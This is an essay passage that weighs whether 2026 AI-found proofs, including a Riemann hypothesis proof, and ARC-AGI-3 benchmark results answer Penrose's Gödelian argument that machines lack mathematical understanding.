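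Perhaps machines can only recombine existing ideas and cannot invent new ones. Asvin G. illustrates the difference by asking whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Trying arrangements could take for ever. The new idea is to consider the colours. Each domino covers one light and one dark square, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Before the autumn's proofs, Asvin G. argued that AI systems search with fixed concepts and cannot create a new one while working on a single problem. This seems too strong even as an account of how they work, since a language model can write down a new definition and then reason with it.

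The Riemann proof should be a good test, because Tao said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, mostly combined familiar ideas. He says the November proof seems to have "completely different ingredients". James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of the November proof is conceptually new.

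Buzzard, who helped to verify the proof, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but did not know what it was. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) distinguishes mathematical knowledge, which the community gained when Lean certified the proof, from an understanding of why the argument works, which it still lacks. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Eugenia Cheng goes further and denies that the proof is mathematics at all. She compares it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, which has nothing to do with mountaineering. She may be right about what mathematicians value, but Penrose's claim implied that a machine could not find the proof.

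Penrose's position is harder to defend because Alpöge did not understand parts of the proof. If Claude understood them, a computer can have mathematical understanding. If it didn't, nobody understood them when the proof was finished, so finding a deep proof doesn't require understanding all of it.

None of this refutes the argument from Gödel's theorem. Any theorem Lean accepts is by definition provable in a formal system, and neither Lucas nor Penrose denied that a machine could prove any particular theorem of such a system. A program could do so just by printing the 17 million lines. Their claim is about everything an idealised mind could ever prove, and no finite list of theorems can establish that limit for machines or for people. Lean also has a Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove if it is consistent.

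Koellner's example of a system whose consistency nobody knew was Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. The hypothesis has since been proved, so the system is consistent. People learned this from a long proof that a computer helped to find, not from any special ability to see that systems are consistent.

### Cleverness and consciousness

In interviews in the mid-2020s, Penrose said "artificial intelligence" is the wrong name because intelligence requires understanding, which requires consciousness. He preferred "artificial cleverness". On this view, a computer could prove every conjecture on the Clay Institute's list and still not be intelligent.

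If this is only a point about the word, no achievement could disprove it, and machines could still do everything that people do. Searle would have accepted that. But Penrose also believes that consciousness affects behaviour, so on his view conscious people should be able to do something that computers can't. He once suggested judging a blocked chess position and finding mathematical insights as examples. The remaining candidates include recognising that an unfamiliar set of axioms is sound and choosing new axioms that mathematicians come to accept.

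Logicians could test this by writing new formal systems, hiding contradictions in some of them, and asking people and machines which ones to trust and why. If machines matched the best logicians year after year, including on systems unlike any in the published literature, Penrose's view would be very hard to defend. He could answer that the machines were again only being clever. But if he said this after every success, he would in effect have moved to position B on his own list, which holds that a computer without awareness can still behave exactly as a person does.

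### Where machines still fall behind

Penrose's view would gain support from a kind of task that people find easy and machines keep failing at. For a few months in 2026, the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 looked like a candidate. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every game. Machines improved quickly:

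| Date and conditions | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| November 2026, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November 2026, standard setup | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| November 2026, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The gap of almost 30 points between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores shows that its performance still depends heavily on the software around it. A person who can play a game doesn't usually need the controls rebuilt first. But this weakness mostly disappeared in eight months, so it was probably never a limit on what computation can do.

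A more lasting difference may be between tasks whose results are easy to check and tasks whose results are not. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on checkable and on open-ended tasks. The physicist Vishnu Jejjala makes a similar point in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. The Yang–Mills proof had a fixed target, an existing strategy and a computer to verify every line, whereas someone looking for a quantum theory of gravity must first decide which physical principles to adopt.

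Feedback could explain this difference. Developers can train a model on millions of problems if a program can check the answers, and Lean does this very well for mathematical proofs. Nobody has a comparable way to check judgement about which question to study, and feedback on a research programme may take decades. Penrose built his case on mathematical proof, where he expected computers to lack something essential, but they have made some of their most impressive advances there. He could reply that open-ended judgement is where consciousness matters. If the problem is poor feedback, machines should improve at open-ended work as developers find ways to assess it. If they still fail after that, Penrose will have better evidence than he has now.
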